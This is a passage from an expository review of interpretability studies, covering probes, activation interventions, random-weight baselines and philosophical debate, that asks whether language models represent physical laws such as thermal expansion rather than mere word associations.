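A model may also use both the law in the prompt and recalled physics. Suppose that the change along the direction for "longer" is 3 units with the correct law and −1 with the reversed law. If the two influences add, the prompt contributes (3 + 1)/2, or 2 units, and recalled physics contributes (3 − 1)/2, or 1 unit. A study that used only correct laws would measure only the total of 3 and couldn't separate the two contributions. Leading models reverted to ordinary physics in Decay World, which suggests that recalled laws can persist even when the evidence in a prompt contradicts them.

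Even clear evidence that the model recalls physics wouldn't show whether it represents rewordings as equivalent. The score of 39 out of 40 comes from comparing different laws, so it mainly measures how well the model separates them. To test whether rewordings of the same law are represented similarly, researchers would have to compare the state change from "a 10 m steel rail is heated by 20 K" to its cooled version with the change from "the day gets hotter and the metal track grows a little" to a version about a colder day. The everyday version would have to leave out "grows", or the text would give away the answer.

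These two changes, both caused by warming, should also be more similar to each other than either is to the change for a rail under a growing load. That rail also gets longer, so a general signal for "longer" would make all three changes similar. Only a representation of the mechanism would bring the two warming changes closer together.

### What the interventions moved

In the last part, Buehler altered internal states in 12 matched cases. In every case, the interventions shifted the answer probabilities in both directions, towards or away from the physically appropriate outcome. If each case were one coin flip, all 12 would succeed by chance once in 4,096 tries.

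Success in both directions is less demanding than it may seem. A common kind of intervention adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the state. For small α, the effect on the answer is approximately

change in log [p(longer) / p(shorter)] = α (o_longer − o_shorter) · Jv

where o_longer and o_shorter are the rows of the output matrix for the two words and J is the Jacobian for that prompt. Changing the sign of α changes the sign of the result. A small push that makes "longer" more likely will therefore make it less likely when reversed, and the second success adds little evidence.

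The formula also shows that any vector favouring "longer" over "shorter" will work, whether it represents thermal expansion, a general increase or only the word "longer". The review raises this concern about some of Anthropic's own interventions, which may only change how likely the model is to output a particular token.

Buehler also copied states between runs, and the copied states carried opposing decision signals across different mechanisms and answer formats. The transfer between formats makes it less likely that the states contain only an answer letter, because the letter "A" would be of little use to a model that had to reply in words. But the transfer between mechanisms limits how specific the signal can be. If a state from a prompt about a rail changes an answer about silicon, the part responsible can't be specific to thermal expansion.

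The transferred part could still be physical, for example if it represented "hotter". Copying a state from the heated rail into a run about heated silicon would test this. If the state carries "hotter", the answer should still be that the resistance falls, because the silicon is already hot. If the state carries "increase", the answer should move towards the resistance rising, which is wrong. Buehler's phrase "decision signals" fits "increase" better.

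Testing a question without any physics, such as whether 7 is greater than 5, could show whether the signal is even more general. Numerical comparison explained the neighbourhoods of the 72 prompts, so it is a plausible source of this signal too. In Yu's experiments on causal questions, a state copied from an unrelated question with the same predicted answer worked almost as well as one from the matching question.

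Researchers can also compare the effect of changing an intermediate step with that of changing the answer. For the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model has to get from champagne to France and then to Paris. According to the review, Anthropic's researchers found that on questions like this, swapping the unstated country in the middle layers was more effective than swapping the city. A vector that only promoted the answer wouldn't produce this pattern. In the review's own tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, the difference was smaller on some prompts.

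The corresponding test for the rail would swap "hotter" with "colder" in one run and "longer" with "shorter" in another. If the first swap worked better in the middle layers, the model would seem to use temperature as an intermediate step in reaching its answer. Running the same test on silicon would show whether the same swap has the opposite effect there, as the physics requires.

Outsiders can try much of this on the same model. In *jspace lenses*, solarkyle has published a Jacobian lens for Gemma-4-E4B-it, fitted on 100 passages of Wikipedia text, and lenses for larger open models such as Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.6-27B. Researchers could use the Gemma-4-E4B-it lens to look for mechanism words in their own materials descriptions. Only Anthropic can run the corresponding tests on Claude.

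## Whether a shared representation is used and whether it was learned

Buehler's materials experiments measured how a small model's states change with the physics. Getting from similar states to the conclusion that a model has learned to understand physics takes an argument with four premises:

1. The model's states agree across rewordings by more than shared words and format can explain.
2. Training produced this agreement.
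3. The model uses it to answer.
4. It carries over to unfamiliar cases.

The conclusion needs all four premises. The agreement might come from a network's architecture rather than training, or the network might learn it but not use it. Most experiments test only one premise, and several of the clearest experiments used networks that aren't language models.

### Agreement without a shared word

A description can avoid a technical term and still contain many of the words that usually accompany it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much such associations can account for, using static word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word tends to appear near. A word has the same vector in every sentence, and averaging the vectors of a text discards word order.

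One test used stories in which a character feels one of 12 emotions, written under instructions not to use the emotion's name or its synonyms. Averaged word vectors were still enough to identify the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Vectors for the emotion names alone, with no training stories, were enough to identify it for 28% to 33%.

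The platform remark could resemble the textbook sentence for the same reason, because "hotter", "metal" and "grows" often appear near "thermal expansion".

The best reply is to use texts that this kind of averaging can't tell apart, such as the two foils in which temperature and tension swap roles. Barenholtz accepts that averaged vectors can't test cases where the wording stays nearly constant. The agreement premise is therefore safest when a model's states show both closeness and separation. Even then, the model might be using associations between phrases, which are richer than those between single words.

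### What an untrained network already shows

Researchers test whether training produced the agreement by repeating the measurement on a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied this baseline to BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Probes on BERT's averaged states distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

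An untrained network can do this because it gives each token its own random list of numbers, and its random layers mix these lists without erasing them. A probe can then learn which lists go with words such as "awful". An untrained network would also separate the heated rail from the cooled one, because the tokens differ. Nothing in it would place the platform remark near the textbook sentence, unless both sat in the same template. This baseline is therefore harder to beat on separation than on closeness.

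The comparison gives a p-value, the probability of such a high score if training made no difference. If b of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only ten, it is 1/11, or about 0.09, so even a perfect result would miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

Researchers can also randomise part of a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and randomised the layers above them. A probe for the latitude and longitude of places had an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings and 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones by a small but statistically clear margin. Both versions used trained embeddings, so this comparison shows only what training the layers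 adds.

Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang, who introduced them in 2019, gave each word a random label and trained the usual kind of probe to predict it. For the rails, a researcher could flip a coin to label each of the nouns "rail", "rod", "wire" and "track" as A or B, train a probe on those labels, then test it on new sentences with the same nouns. The probe can succeed only by memorising each noun's label. If a probe scores 95% on whether the object gets longer and 93% on the coin-flip labels, memorisation could explain the 95%, so it is weak evidence that the network represents the change in length. The 95% would be much stronger evidence if the probe scored only 55% on the coin-flip labels.

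Researchers can answer the dead-salmon objection by reporting how much better a probe does on the trained network than on random copies of it, using a probe that fails the control task. Anyone can run this comparison on Gemma-4-E4B-it, but outsiders can't run it on the leading models.

### Learning physics or learning which words occur together

Even if training clearly produced the agreement, the model may have learned about words rather than physics. Gurnee and Tegmark's 2024 work on maps and timelines is the best-studied example of this problem. They showed that probes could use the states of Llama-2 models to predict where places are and when historical figures died. They took this as evidence of a model of the world.

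Barenholtz reran the analysis with static vectors. Some belonged to single words, and others to whole Wikipedia articles, so that Paris in France and Paris in Texas had separate vectors. On the items that all the methods covered, the results were:

| Source of the prediction | R² for latitude | Correlation within countries (latitude) | Median error | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
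| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.21 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.36 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Llama-2 was the most accurate on places, but much of its score came from putting them in the right country. Predicting each place's latitude as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96. Every method did poorly within countries. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent from the probe's training, every method did worse than predicting that continent's average position. The article vectors had one advantage, since a language model has to identify the place or person from the name alone.

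Grouping descriptions by mechanism is like sorting places by country, and it could succeed because texts about warming metal share a vocabulary. A finer test would be whether the states order the rails by how much they lengthen. A 10 m steel rail lengthens by 2.4 mm when heated by 20 K and by 3.6 mm when heated by 30 K, while a 20 m rail heated by 30 K lengthens by 7.2 mm. Word associations could link "heated" with "longer", but they wouldn't easily give the product αLΔT for new combinations of numbers. A probe can read two numbers from a state and combine them itself, so the baseline would need to be given the length and temperature change separately.

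The earlier examples of water that shrinks as it warms and invented laws could also help separate physics from word associations. Training a probe for the direction of change on some mechanisms and testing it on one it has never seen could help too.

Word statistics can themselves carry real information about the world. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and that words about time follow a similar pattern. The paper proves that this pattern alone produces curved maps and timelines in simple word-embedding models, and larger language models show similar shapes. Text may carry information about heat and length in the same way, though nobody has shown this for physical laws. The paper also argues that models use this geometry in their calculations,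 but establishing that takes a different kind of experiment.

### Encoded but not used

A model can encode a quantity perfectly and still not use it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, demonstrated this with networks that predict how physical systems move, none of which was a language model. Most were small and trained on systems such as pendulums and electrical circuits. The largest was Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter network for fluid flow.

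The main example is a swinging pendulum without friction, whose energy stays constant. The network received the pendulum's current state and predicted the next one. A probe recovered the energy from its internal states with an R² of 1.00. Liao and Cao then took the direction û that the probe had found and replaced the state's component along it with the component from a pendulum with a different energy:

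h′ = h + û (û · h_donor − û · h)

They ran the rest of the network and calculated τ, the correlation between the change in the output and the difference in energy. A τ near 1 means that the output changes in line with the new energy, and a τ near 0 means that it does not. For the predicted next state, τ was −0.01. They then trained a new read-out on the same unchanged states to predict how far the pendulum swings before turning back, which depends on its energy. For that read-out, τ was 0.97.

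The next state follows from the current angle and speed, so the network didn't need the energy to predict it. A language model could likewise encode that two rail descriptions are equivalent without needing that information to predict the next word.

The pendulum result is good evidence that a successful probe doesn't establish that the network uses the information the probe finds. It is weaker evidence about how the training objective changes a network, because the researchers added the second read-out themselves and the network stayed the same. An experiment with a simulated wave shows the effect of the objective more directly. A network trained to predict the wave's next state hardly encoded its energy, with an R² of 0.13, while one trained on a target that depended on energy reached 0.99.

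An edit can also change the output without showing that the network uses the representation. Linear momentum is mass times velocity, and the network outputs velocities, so editing the momentum direction can change them for purely algebraic reasons. Liao and Cao treat such cases as confounded. The same problem arises in a language model when the edited direction simply makes the word "longer" more likely.

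Editing can also make a quantity look unused when the network does use it. If the network stores several copies of the quantity, editing one leaves the others intact. Liao and Cao checked for this by editing up to 16 directions at once, and energy still had no effect on the next-state prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that large networks often contain several routes that could produce the same behaviour. A successful edit may therefore activate a route that the network doesn't normally take.

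Evidence that language models use shared representations is mixed. Opiełka and colleagues found that the attention heads whose outputs depended least on format were mostly not the ones that affected answers most. But disabling four heads in Qwen changed its confidence on physics problems, and Buehler's interventions shifted Gemma's answers in all 12 cases. None of these experiments shows that a model answers by using a representation shared across rewordings of the same physical law.

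### Grouping states by what they can do next

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, propose a way to compare states that doesn't depend on whether they look alike. They record a language model's state after it has read a description, then continue the text with many different later tasks. Two states count as equivalent if the model's answers to all of these tasks have nearly the same probabilities. The distance between states h and h′ is

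distance = average over tasks k of JS[p(y | h, k), p(y | h′, k)]

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

For example, suppose warming has lengthened one rail by 2.4 mm and a winch has stretched another by the same amount. A model should give the same answer for both rails when asked how much the length changed, but different answers when asked what happens when the winch lets go. Two wordings of the warming case, however, should lead to the same answer to every question that both give enough information to answer. This criterion resembles Zhang and Xu's definition of equivalence, but uses follow-up questions instead of experiments.

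Ma and colleagues included both kinds of comparison in their tests, which used networks of relations, simple computer programs and logical proofs rather than physics. Some pairs of program states gave the same current value but different values after a later instruction. Some groups of descriptions expressed the same underlying state in different words.

The next experiment tested whether one compact code could serve all the later tasks or whether each task needed its own. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, the shared code gave the shortest description of the model's behaviour, 0.216 and 0.294 nats shorter than the best alternative, respectively. Inserting the shared code from one run into another produced the intended change 91% of the time, compared with 72% for task-specific codes.

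The shared code was more compact, but hardly more accurate. In Qwen, the average distance between the model's original answers and those from the reconstructed state was 0.341 for the shared code and 0.343 for separate codes. This distance can't exceed 0.69 in nats, or 1 in bits, so all the codes lost a good deal of information. On 16 small networks whose structure the researchers knew, the method identified 14 correctly, but it found a shared code in one of the 12 that didn't have one.

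For physics, the choice of follow-up questions would matter most. If none of them mentioned the winch, the two lengthened rails could look equivalent. The method also measures equivalence by the model's own answers, so a model that applied the wrong physics consistently would pass. Researchers would still have to check those answers against the physical law.

### Carrying over to unfamiliar cases

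A representation might work only for familiar kinds of text. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, tested a language model, Qwen3-14B, on numerical data. They simulated three masses connected by springs and gave the model a short description of the task, followed by the masses' positions as rows of numbers. The model had to predict the third mass's position over 32 further steps, given the correct positions of the other two at each step. Its predictions improved as the history grew from 32 to 512 steps.

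Song and colleagues recorded the model's internal state just before each prediction and correlated each number in it with the system's energy, which never appeared in the prompt. Some numbers correlated strongly, especially when the model had a longer history to work from, while random values of a similar size didn't produce the same pattern. Correlations with kinetic and potential energy, which vary over time, were strongest in the middle layers and were higher when the prediction succeeded than when it failed.

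The total energy result is less convincing than the results for kinetic and potential energy, which change from step to step. Without friction, each simulated system keeps the same total energy throughout. The comparison used 20 successful and 20 failed runs, so each set contains only 20 different energies. A state in this model contains 5,120 numbers, and if those numbers varied independently, two or three of them would be expected to have a correlation above 0.7 with total energy by chance. A fair random baseline would, like total energy, have to stay constant within each run.

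Song and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the state contributed to the predicted digits. In successful runs, the parts that correlated more with energy tended to contribute more, particularly in the middle layers. In failed runs, the two were only weakly related. This suggests that the model uses the energy-related parts, but the researchers didn't change those parts to test whether the predictions changed too. Most of the failures were also of the same kind, with the model predicting a nearly constant position.

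The experiment shows that energy-related structure can appear when a language model reads numbers, but not that the same structure appears when the model reads about springs in words. Researchers could test this by checking whether a probe trained on the numerical runs also works on written descriptions of the same systems.

Testing for transfer by retraining a model can distort the result. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, studied this in networks for fluid flow and planetary orbits, none of which were language models. They compared a simple linear probe on unchanged states with full fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network to predict the physical quantity. They tested both on simulations outside the range of the training data:

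| Method | Orbits: correlation with the true force | Supernova: average error in energy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 142% |
| Linear probe on unchanged states | 0.91 | 140% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 18% |

In the orbit test, fine-tuning made the original network seem to lack physics that it did represent. The fine-tuning data contained only one value for the star's mass, and the retrained network lost much of its information about speed and distance. In the supernova test, the retrained network must have learned the explosion's energy during fine-tuning, because the original network had predicted the explosion badly and the probe found almost no information about its energy. Fine-tuning therefore made the original network seem to represent a quantity that it did not.

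The orbit experiment repeated the one in which Vafa and colleagues had failed to recover Newton's law. The two results are compatible because a network can contain a quantity without using it, as the pendulum shows. Internò and colleagues showed that the original states contained much of the information about force, and the formula they recovered included a 1/r² term along with a term that Newton's law doesn't have. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network would use such information when learning a new task.

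The same caution applies to language models. Yu's probe identified the stories behind causal questions more often after retraining than before, so its later scores partly reflected the retraining. Even on unchanged states, a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

### Commonplace, impossible and nonsensical events

A study from Brown University offers broader evidence that language models represent constraints on the physical world. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used sets of sentences that differ by a word or two. Chilling a drink with ice is commonplace, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" nonsensical. They recorded the state at the final full stop and averaged the differences between two categories to obtain a direction:

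v = average of (state for category A − state for category B)

Given a new pair of sentences, the researchers assigned category A to the sentence whose state had the larger dot product with v. They tested 11 open models, from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B, and the method worked much better in those with at least two billion parameters. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* reports about 85% accuracy for the most similar pairs of categories, such as improbable and impossible. Guessing would give 50%, since each pair of sentences contains one from each category.

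These directions did at least as well as the probability the model assigned to each sentence, and often much better. That fits how people judge events. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), the source of the original sentences, people rated impossible and nonsensical events as about equally unlikely but could still tell them apart.

The states also contained information about where people disagree. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The predictions from Gemma-2-9B's states were 94%, 67% and 25% for staying awake for five hours, five days and five years, and the actual shares were 100%, 53% and 5%. Predictions based on sentence probability stayed near 60% for all three. The predicted percentages came from a regression fitted to people's answers about other sentences, so they aren't the language model's own estimates.

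The study supports the view that these models distinguish events that break physical laws from merely unusual ones, but it doesn't show that they represent the laws themselves. The original impossible sentences broke physical laws, as in baking a cake inside a freezer, but the same direction also worked for biological impossibilities, such as being born with wings. The direction therefore seems to represent impossibility in general. Lepori and colleagues suggest that future work study a controlled set of different physical violations.

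Word associations may explain part of the result, because "chilling" and "fire" make an odd combination. Frequency alone is a less likely explanation, because the original sentences had similar estimated frequencies across the categories. The directions also worked on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which averaged word vectors can't separate. But those pairs test whether the buyer is alive rather than whether an event obeys physics.

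Replacing "ice" with "fire" keeps most of the words but changes the event, so the study tests whether the model separates different events, not whether it recognizes the same event reworded. Testing that would also require descriptions of one event in different words, such as "someone chilled a drink using fire" and "the flame made the lemonade colder". The model's states for both should fall on the impossible side and should also share something that its state for the cake in the freezer lacks.

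### A degree of understanding or word statistics

Philosophers disagree about what such results would mean even if all four premises held. Beckmann and Queloz argue that understanding comes in degrees and describe three levels. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. Principled understanding replaces separate facts with a general rule that explains them.

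In the rail example, a representation of thermal expansion that responds to both the textbook sentence and the platform remark would count as conceptual understanding. Representing that this rail is steel and has become hotter would belong to the second level. Principled understanding would require something like the calculation αLΔT, which works for any material once α is known. Most of the evidence about rewordings concerns the first level, conceptual understanding.

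Beckmann and Queloz support their view with a phenomenon called grokking. Some networks first memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones, then suddenly begin to generalise after much more training. The network's internal complexity often falls at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced memorised cases with a simpler rule. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model may run several mechanisms side by side for one task, so its understanding could be very unlike a person's.

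The opposing view is that a model trained to predict words learns only patterns among words. The simplest version treats a language model as a huge table of which words follow which. This doesn't easily explain grokking, or correct answers to foils that use the same words in new roles. On a more careful version, the patterns can be rich and flexible but aren't about anything outside the text. Barenholtz argues only that a successful probe can't distinguish a model of the world from word associations, not that language models lack world models.

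Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, clarifies the disagreement by separating two kinds of meaning. Inferential meaning consists of relations between pieces of text, as when "the rail was heated" supports "the rail got longer". Referential meaning connects words to things, such as actual rails. Søgaard argues that many people who call language models "all syntax" would probably accept that the models have inferential meaning, because the models generalise to texts they haven't memorised.

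The dispute over referential meaning is harder to resolve. Some philosophers think a model's concepts can refer to things if the concepts are organised in the same way as the things. Others think reference comes from taking part in a chain of communication, as a child learns a name from people who already use it. On a third view, only chatbots trained with human feedback have referential meaning. Søgaard combines the first two accounts and holds that language models have both kinds of meaning.

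Part of the disagreement is therefore factual. If a model's states tracked αLΔT for an invented alloy, and changing those states changed its answers as the law requires, it would be hard to maintain that the model had learned only which words accompany "heated". The rest of the disagreement is about what to call that result. People who think matching structure is enough would call it a degree of understanding, while those who think reference requires contact with actual rails could accept every measurement and still call it word statistics.
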